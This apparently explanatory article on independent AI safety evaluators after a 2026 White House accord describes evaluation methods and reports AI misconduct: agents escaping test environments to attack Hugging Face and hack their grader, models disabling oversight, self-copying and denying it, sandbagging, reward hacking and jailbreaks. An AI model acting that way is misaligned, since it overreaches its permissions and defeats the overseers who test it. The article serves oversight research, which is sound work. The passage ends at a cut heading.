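# Independent AI safety evaluators after the September 2026 White House accord

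## How outside evaluation became a company promise

Third-party AI safety evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models or review the companies' safety practices. Most of their work concerns the frontier AI companies, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator might test whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, or whether it cheats on a task when cheating is easy, then report the result to the company and, where the contract allows, to the public. The field dates from about 2022, and most of its organisations are small.

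Until 2026, outside evaluators worked largely at the invitation of AI companies. That changed, at least on paper, on 12 September of that year, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access resembling an employee's. On 29 September, six companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (hereafter the accord), a voluntary agreement in which each company promises, among other things, to have an independent outsider assess its safety controls. The two chief executives' promises went further than the accord on what evaluators get to see.

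### Insiders, officials and outsiders

Every frontier AI company employs people to test its own models. These teams know the models better than outsiders can, because they have the training data, the checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), logs of the model's recent activity, and access to the engineers. But they also answer to executives with a release date to meet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is one newspaper's account of one company, and the same executives might have ignored an outsider too, but an outsider can, in principle, take the warning to someone else.

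Governments test models as well. The best-known government body is the UK AI Security Institute. The British government set it up in its science and technology department in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Taxpayers fund it, its staff can work with secret material on subjects like biological weapons, and it can report problems directly to ministers. But it has tested models by agreement with the companies, without a legal right to demand them. The United States has a smaller counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

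A third-party evaluator lacks an insider's knowledge and an official's authority. It depends on the company for access, usually under a contract that also governs what the evaluator may publish. In return, the company gets a judgement from people who do not work for it. A sceptical public will give that judgement more weight than the company's own word, provided people believe the evaluator was free to investigate and report its findings.

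An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the company, with access to its systems and people. In the most demanding version, the evaluator has employee-level access, meaning access comparable to that of company staff who assess the same risks.

### Who the evaluators are

Six names come up most often. They differ a good deal in what they are and in what they know:

- METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own, and it studies the risk that such agents slip out of their developers' control. An agent, here, is a model that acts by itself over many steps, for instance by writing and running code.
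- Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023, specialises in scheming: a model covertly working against its developer's intentions in pursuit of other goals.
- SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works on biological risk and tests how much help a model could give to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory founded in 2024, builds software for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them.
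- Goodfire is a San Francisco company with venture-capital backing. Its field is interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations and work out what produces a given behaviour.
- Faculty is a British AI company that Accenture, the consulting group, agreed to buy in January 2026. It tests models for misuse risks as a commercial service, alongside a general business in applied AI.

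"Independent evaluation" can mean quite different things depending on whom a company invites. A biologist at SecureBio and an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, for example, could study the same model and ask entirely different questions.

### Testing by invitation

One of the first outside tests of a frontier model took place in early 2023, when OpenAI let a team from the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources. The team, which later split off and became METR, worked with early versions of the model before its release. It could not retrain them to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had access to the version released to the public. It found the model ineffective at copying itself, and OpenAI reported the result in its own release document.

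In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that their models would undergo internal and external testing before release. The 2026 accord was therefore not the first time AI companies had pledged outside scrutiny at the White House. Under the 2023 pledge, the companies could decide who tested their models, for how long and with how much access.

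Outside evaluation settled into a routine. A company would give METR, Apollo Research or a government institute access to a finished or nearly finished model for a few days or weeks, then include a few paragraphs on the findings in its release document. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's o3 model for about three weeks in the spring of 2025. Testing only the finished model, shortly before its public release, is called final-checkpoint testing. By that stage the company has often already used the model for its own coding and research, and this internal deployment can cause the company trouble before any customer uses the model. METR said it had done all its early work with the companies under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation required.

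From late 2025, some outside evaluation began to cover companies' own safety reasoning and internal systems. METR published a review of a pilot "sabotage risk report" from Anthropic in October 2025, and another of the report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are, so a reviewer has to judge the company's reasoning as well as the model. One METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, to see where it would fail.

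The biggest step before the September promises was a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk of a "rogue deployment", roughly a set of agents running without the company's knowledge or control. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Four of the six companies that signed the accord had therefore already let an outside group study their internal use of AI, but they had not promised to continue the arrangement.

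### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test environment broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. According to Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

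METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. By then the problem no longer appeared limited to one company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. All of these incidents happened while the company was testing the model, so an outside evaluator who examined only the finished product would have missed them.

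The September promises also had sources other than the Hugging Face attack. By 17 July the heads of the three leading laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulating AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, they agreed on independent testing and on an American-led body to run it, but disagreed about the US government's role. Hassabis wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. In mid-September CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces those talks to Hassabis's July essay and says they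 began before the September alarm. The companies' leaders had therefore accepted the principle of outside testing by midsummer, and Amodei's September essay added the idea of evaluators who stay.

### The promises of 12 September

In his essay, Amodei argued mainly for slowing down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which he saw a swarm of agents behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and third-party evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

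The plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators: each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei put the evaluators first because the other two steps depend on them. A company or government that agrees to slow down needs a way to know that the other side has slowed down too, and the relevant information is on private servers that outsiders cannot see.

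He gave the evaluators three jobs: verifying that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models (roughly, how far a model does what its developers intend). The assessment would cover the "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. This is a much broader role than testing only a model's final checkpoint.

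Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The comparison helps to picture the arrangement but makes it look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for the state and doesn't need the bank's consent, while an embedded evaluator is there because the company agreed. Amodei seems to have recognized this difference, since he called on governments to require other companies to take the same step. Anthropic committed to it immediately and unilaterally.

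The press treated the promise as a major one. Nolan (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. "Permanent" is stronger than Amodei's own word, "ongoing", which allows for the access to end someday.

Altman replied within hours. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", wrote "we will do the same" and said OpenAI would have more to share soon. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), who quotes the reply in *Pacing the frontier*, commented, "This feels big," and noted that the two men seldom agree.

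However, the promise was two sentences long and named no evaluator or date. "Employee-like" was also vague. A salesman and an engineer who can read every training log are both employees, and neither chief executive made clear in that first exchange which of them the evaluator would resemble. The companies worked out terms in agreements in October and November. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

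### The accord of 29 September

The White House took up the subject under some pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, he had lunch with the companies' leaders at the White House and then took questions with them on the driveway for about half an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He posted the signed agreement on Truth Social, his social media platform.

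The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The grander name comes partly from an executive order that Trump signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for SpaceXAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, though most reports call the company xAI. Trump also signed. Altman, who was giving the keynote at an OpenAI event that day, did not. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 pledge, did not sign either.

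Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits". In the wording that the news agency ANI quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and with Mascellino's summary for the end of the last item, the companies undertake the following:

1. They will run "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are the named areas of concern. They will also ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that plainly has the summer's incidents in view.
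2. They will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes whatever does not.
3. They will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. They will designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the people running the controls, to receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and to see that the company remedies any problems.

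The clause on outside auditors is narrower than it looks. According to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, the auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In the wording that ANI quoted, they would assess whether the *controls* do. A company designs its own controls, so weak ones could pass an audit as long as they work as designed. The clause doesn't require the outsider to test a model at all. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves that open, since an auditor ordinarily checks whether an organisation follows its own procedures, while the evaluators in this field became known for trying to get models to misbehave.

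The four commitments also set no deadline and do not specify how often assessments should take place. They do not define "independent", so it is unclear whether a firm qualifies if the company it assesses pays its fees or holds shares in it. They also do not specify what the assessor may see, or whether anyone beyond the company's board will read the result. The verb "partner" suggests a more cooperative relationship than banks have with their examiners. Anthropic had already promised more than this on 12 September, and OpenAI had said it would match Anthropic, so for those two the accord added a board committee and a presidential signature. Even with these gaps, the accord publicly committed the other four signatories to letting an outsider check their controls.

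Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Although he had just signed up to external audits, he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but gave no names.

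Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. But David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that tends to prefer self-regulation, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but acknowledged that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

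Some of the answers may come from the companies. Mascellino reports that they agreed in the accord to meet regularly and set standards and best practices for AI safety, and conceded that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until a legislature does so, the companies to be audited will have a large say in what counts as a proper audit. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord advocated "similar steps" to his own embedded evaluators, although its text does not mention embedding anyone. He also listed auditing and embedded evaluators among the things he wanted Congress to write into law.

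## What the evaluators test for and how

The accord lets each company and its auditor decide what an assessment includes. Evaluators already had several methods to choose from. A capability test measures the most a model can do. A behaviour test measures what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives or cheats when it has the chance. A safeguard test checks whether a company's protections against misuse work. Reviewing a company's own safety reasoning requires different methods.

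Readers need to know which kind of test produced a score to interpret it. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus. If the company has supplied a version without safety training, the answer shows how much useful information the model can provide. If the evaluator is using the public version, the answer mostly shows whether the model refuses. These can vary independently, and the danger to the public depends on both.

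### What a model can do

Evaluators who test for dangerous skills usually want a model with its safety measures off. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this arrangement for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The outside tests included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and assessments of whether the model could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. The groups working on biology and cybersecurity had versions with and without the safety measures. OpenAI also asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists rated how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

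A high score on any of these tests is cause for concern, but passing a virology exam shows only that a model can answer questions at a virologist's level. A novice given the right instructions might still fail in the laboratory, so OpenAI asked its specialists about novices separately.

Low scores are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the tester may have set it up badly, or the model may be deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call "sandbagging". OpenAI has pointed out that changing the "harness", the software that gives an agent tools and keeps track of its progress, can change how well the same model performs. Apollo Research's web page *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside groups read the model's chain of thought,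 the reasoning it writes before answering, because sandbagging may be visible only there.

Success in a cyberattack is often easy to recognise, because the agent either gets into the target or doesn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions eight open-ended challenges that METR set AI agents for its Frontier Risk Report, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents of that spring were good at finding vulnerabilities, where claimed flaws are easy to check, but much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. An attacker could therefore have used them to find plenty of vulnerabilities, but probably not to carry out a whole break-in unnoticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only a few months later, so the weaknesses found that spring are now less reassuring.

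Evaluators also test how well models do AI research, because a model that was good at it could speed up the development of its successors. METR published its latest round of these tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

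No program can mark work like this, so METR's staff must judge it themselves, which makes the test slow and open to dispute. But deciding what is worth measuring is much closer to a senior researcher's job than a coding exercise is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and said the field needed far more work of this kind. The low scores are reassuring only about models' judgement. A model with poor judgement could still speed up AI research a good deal by writing the code, which is the kind of work METR's best-known measure mainly covers.

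### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work alone. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so a model might complete a "two-hour" task in twenty minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR applies it to new models.

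METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

METR then times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For example, if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, METR multiplies the three numbers to get eight, then takes the cube root to get two hours. One very slow worker raises this figure less than they would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no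 reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults.

METR first adjusts the harness on a separate, smaller set of tasks so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons. The model then attempts every task in the main set six times. Afterward, software and staff look for signs that the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The process takes at least a week or two for each model.

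METR now knows how long each task takes a person and how often the model completed it. It fits a logistic curve to these results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, one way to write the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply the curve falls. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% point.

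An imaginary model with h = 16 hours and β = 1 has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task. On a four-hour task, t/h is 1/4 and the chance is 1/1.25, or 80%. On a 64-hour task, t/h is 4 and the chance is 1/5, or 20%. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is only four. METR publishes both, and the 80% horizon is more useful to someone deciding what work they could safely hand to an agent.

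Success rates also vary a good deal between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From hours to a working week

METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 50 minutes in December 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors, uses this figure as its example. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough for the model to fail,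 and METR needs many failures to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. When METR added the result to its public page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article also puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The two figures are roughly consistent. Three doublings from the Opus 4.5 figure of four hours and 50 minutes give just under 39 hours. At 3.6 months each, they would take about 11 months, which is the time between METR's publication of the Opus 4.5 figure and the November update. METR changed its tasks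 in between, so the agreement is only a rough check.

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, projected from the trend at the time that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the present rate, they would reach 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, in a little over seven months. That would be in the summer of 2027, about a year before the paper's earliest date, though the trend might break before then.

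Small choices in the analysis change these numbers. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the times people took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks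 to stronger people, which the re-analysis could not test without more data.

Fithian (2026) raised a different objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Without that assumption, Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. An increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The early part of METR's trend probably overstates progress, but the recent part doesn't have this problem because it is all above 30 minutes.

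The trend is therefore more reliable than any single estimate. A company whose rule took effect at a time horizon of, for example, 40 hours would be relying on a number that could easily be off by a factor of two.

A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because its testers lack a regular employee's knowledge of the project. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Finally, the length has to come from one connected piece of work, so METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

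### What a model tends to do

Evaluators use behaviour tests to find cases in which a model doesn't do what its developer wants. A model that could work alone for a week would be less worrying if it reliably did so. Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models for scheming or the abilities it requires since GPT-4o in August 2024, and has also tested models from Anthropic and Meta. The developer usually supplies a finished or nearly finished checkpoint, which Apollo compares with earlier models.

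The basic method is to put the model in a simulated situation where its task conflicts with what the people in charge want, then see what it does. In the December 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1, the model could switch off its oversight, copy itself elsewhere and manipulate data. Follow-up questions then gave it a chance to deny what it had done. Apollo calls the behaviour "in-context" scheming when the model picks up both its goal and the conflict from the material it reads during the test. Evaluators usually report how often the model deceived or sabotaged across many runs.

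Apollo's sabotage tests can also measure ability, meaning how well a model could spoil work if it tried. In February 2026, Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tasks about sabotaging AI research and outperformed people. In March, it found low rates of sabotage, sandbagging and covert deception in GPT-5.4. The two findings are compatible because the first tests measured ability and the second measured inclination. But a model with that much ability is safe only as long as its inclination to sabotage stays low, so the case for its safety depends more on behaviour tests than it did for weaker models.

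Apollo's summaries tend to be comparative. In July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the recent OpenAI models it used for comparison. This helps a company decide whether a release makes matters worse, but is less useful for judging whether the risk is acceptable. If every model were slightly worse than the last, each could pass a test of this kind while the total change became large. Low rates of scheming are also weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test, and in May Apollo observed its highest rate of such recognition to date in Meta's Muse Spark.

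METR is more sceptical of invented scenarios. For its Frontier Risk Report, it collected actual incidents from the companies' public documents, from their private reports to METR, and from cases where agents cheated in METR's own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of behavioural tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It rated each incident on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, and on deceptiveness, which covers steps to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent that openly uses a forbidden server would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness.

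Apollo can repeat a scenario hundreds of times and compare models fairly, but the scenario is artificial. METR's incidents mostly happened during real work, but somebody had to notice them, so a company with poor monitoring would look better than one that catches everything.

Cheating on ordinary tasks is easier to count. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of "reward hacking", in which an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it. Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which it cheated. Among four models released within a week of one another in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was more than 20 times the lowest.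 The general state of the technology can't explain so wide a gap, which suggests that a developer's choices matter a good deal.

But a buyer can't tell from the figure why a model cheats less. In July Apollo published research suggesting that models in training increasingly do whatever they predict their grader will reward. A model that had learned to do what graders reward might rarely cheat when tested for cheating and still behave badly when it judged that it wasn't being graded.

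### Whether the safeguards hold

In a safeguard test, the tester acts as an attacker, using the model much as a member of the public would and trying to get harmful help from it. Testers often use a "jailbreak", a way of wording or staging a request that gets past the model's refusals.

Gray Swan runs such tests for chemical and biological weapons on 54 models, using both single messages and longer conversations. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. The score is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%, in the same order.

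These percentages are small, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one break after 24 attempts. At 6.2%, it would take 11. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and a company may close a suspicious account, so these figures only illustrate the scale. Even so, a safeguard with a single-digit break rate slows a determined attacker but doesn't stop them. How much harm follows depends on what information the model can provide, which the capability tests measure.

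Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models, with the models' names hidden. In its competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. About a quarter of the participants, 1,179 people, broke a model at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Crowds supply attacks that a small team would not have thought of, and Gray Swan reuses them in its own tests.

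A model that refuses everything, including a student's homework question about viruses, would do well if judged on break rates alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that tries to correct for this. The company, best known for comparing models' performance and price, gives each model harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The index combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Higher scores are better, and refusals count for more. Four of the five component tests are public. The fifth, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used.

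The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without added safety filters. These setups fairly reflect what an attacker would face. However, filters may account for part of a proprietary model's score, so readers can't tell from the index which model has better safety training.

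### Examining the company's argument

The tests described so far need little more than a model and some computing power. Others need resources that only a large AI company has, and for those an outsider may do better to check the company's work than to repeat it. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. It tried to retrain the models to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, to see whether somebody else could, and invited outsiders to criticise its methods and results. The outsiders recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of them, recorded which, and explained why it declined the rest.

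Evaluators also review the broader arguments in companies' risk reports. METR has reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated AI research. A company might argue that its models cannot do a certain dangerous thing because they failed a set of tests. The reviewer asks whether the tests would have caught the ability, whether the company left out unfavorable evidence, and whether the conclusion would still follow if one of the assumptions were wrong. The reviewer then gives a written opinion, not a score. A reviewer can agree that the risk is low but reject the company's reasons for thinking so, which readers will miss if they look only at the verdict.

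METR's Frontier Risk Report went beyond the companies' own arguments and examined what the AI agents inside each company could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company's defences would stop them. To judge what the agents could do, METR combined results from six benchmarks and its eight open-ended challenges with information from the companies about their everyday use of AI. For this kind of risk, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than testing a model's final checkpoint.

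Evaluators can also assess a company's own safety tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce wants to know how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If they capture these poorly, even a long record of good results would be weak evidence that OpenAI's models don't behave in these ways. Evaluators also stress-test the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

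### Apollo's four claims

Claim-based assessment is the most formal way of examining a company. The developer commits to specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design for the risk of scheming and draws on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Six of Apollo's staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI is the first company to try claim-based assessment with Apollo on this scale.

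Their subject is "subversion", a narrower idea than scheming in general. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the question is whether models ever attempt to undermine the alignment and control of themselves or their successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke the model, do not bring out subversion.
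3. Models have not attempted subversion while the company was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The claim about training would fail if Apollo Research found a training exercise that rewarded the model more for getting round a control than for respecting it. To find this, Apollo would have to look at how OpenAI made the model. Apollo has argued that a "training-run assessment" should cover intermediate checkpoints, records of what the model did in training, the reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs. A steady rise in subversive behaviour across checkpoints would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody could identify the exercise responsible. Apollo's July research on models that learn to please their graders already hints at a related problem. Pleasing graders is not subversion,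 but the research shows that training can unintentionally push a model away from what people asked for.

The plainest refutation of the claim about tests would be a realistic scenario in which the model repeatedly tampers with its oversight without being told or heavily prompted to. Apollo could also show that the tests were too weak to count. For example, a model that recognised them as tests might have behaved well only for that reason. Apollo's October version of the claim is that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes, is only that the tests do not elicit this propensity. A company could satisfy OpenAI's version with a model that hides its tendencies well, so much depends on how strictly Apollo interprets "strong".

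A single genuine episode in the company's records would refute the claim about internal use, but it may be hard to agree on what counts as one. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, they arguably defeated a control on themselves, which comes close to Apollo's definition. But this happened during testing, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were pursuing a better score and weren't trying to undermine their oversight. Apollo and OpenAI need to settle such cases before they search the records, or each will be free to classify the awkward ones afterwards. A clean record also proves little unless the company would have noticed an attempt, so this claim depends on the one about detection.

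The claim about detection would be refuted if a model subverted a control and its written reasoning showed no sign of it. Evidence that a model could plan something so complicated without writing its reasoning down would also weaken the claim, even if the model had never done so. METR compared models' performance with and without written reasoning on four benchmarks and found that the most advanced models of early 2026 needed the writing for hard tasks. That supports the claim for those models, but later models may need it less, so each new generation needs to be tested again.

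These claims are much easier to refute than to establish. A single bad episode would refute the claim about internal use, but the team could find none in four months and still have found one in a fifth. A careful report can therefore provide useful evidence, though not proof, by describing how hard Apollo looked and what problems it would probably have found if they existed.

Claim-based assessment also depends on choosing the right claims. A company that wrote its own could pick claims that were true but irrelevant. That risk is smaller in this pilot because Apollo published its list six weeks before OpenAI announced the agreement. METR's planned work at OpenAI is more open-ended. Mowshowitz reports that METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own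 priorities within that run. Such a search can find problems that nobody had thought to write a claim about.

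## Three views of who should check the companies

By the autumn of 2026, AI executives, White House officials and safety researchers broadly agreed that somebody should check the frontier AI companies, but they disagreed about who should do it and what should happen after a bad result. Apollo Research and others want outsiders to work inside the companies. The White House prefers the industry to police itself. Other critics think no arrangement will hold unless the law compels companies to take part. METR, for example, can search OpenAI's training records only because OpenAI agreed.

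People can hold more than one of these views. Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and signed the largely self-policing accord 17 days later.

### Working inside the company

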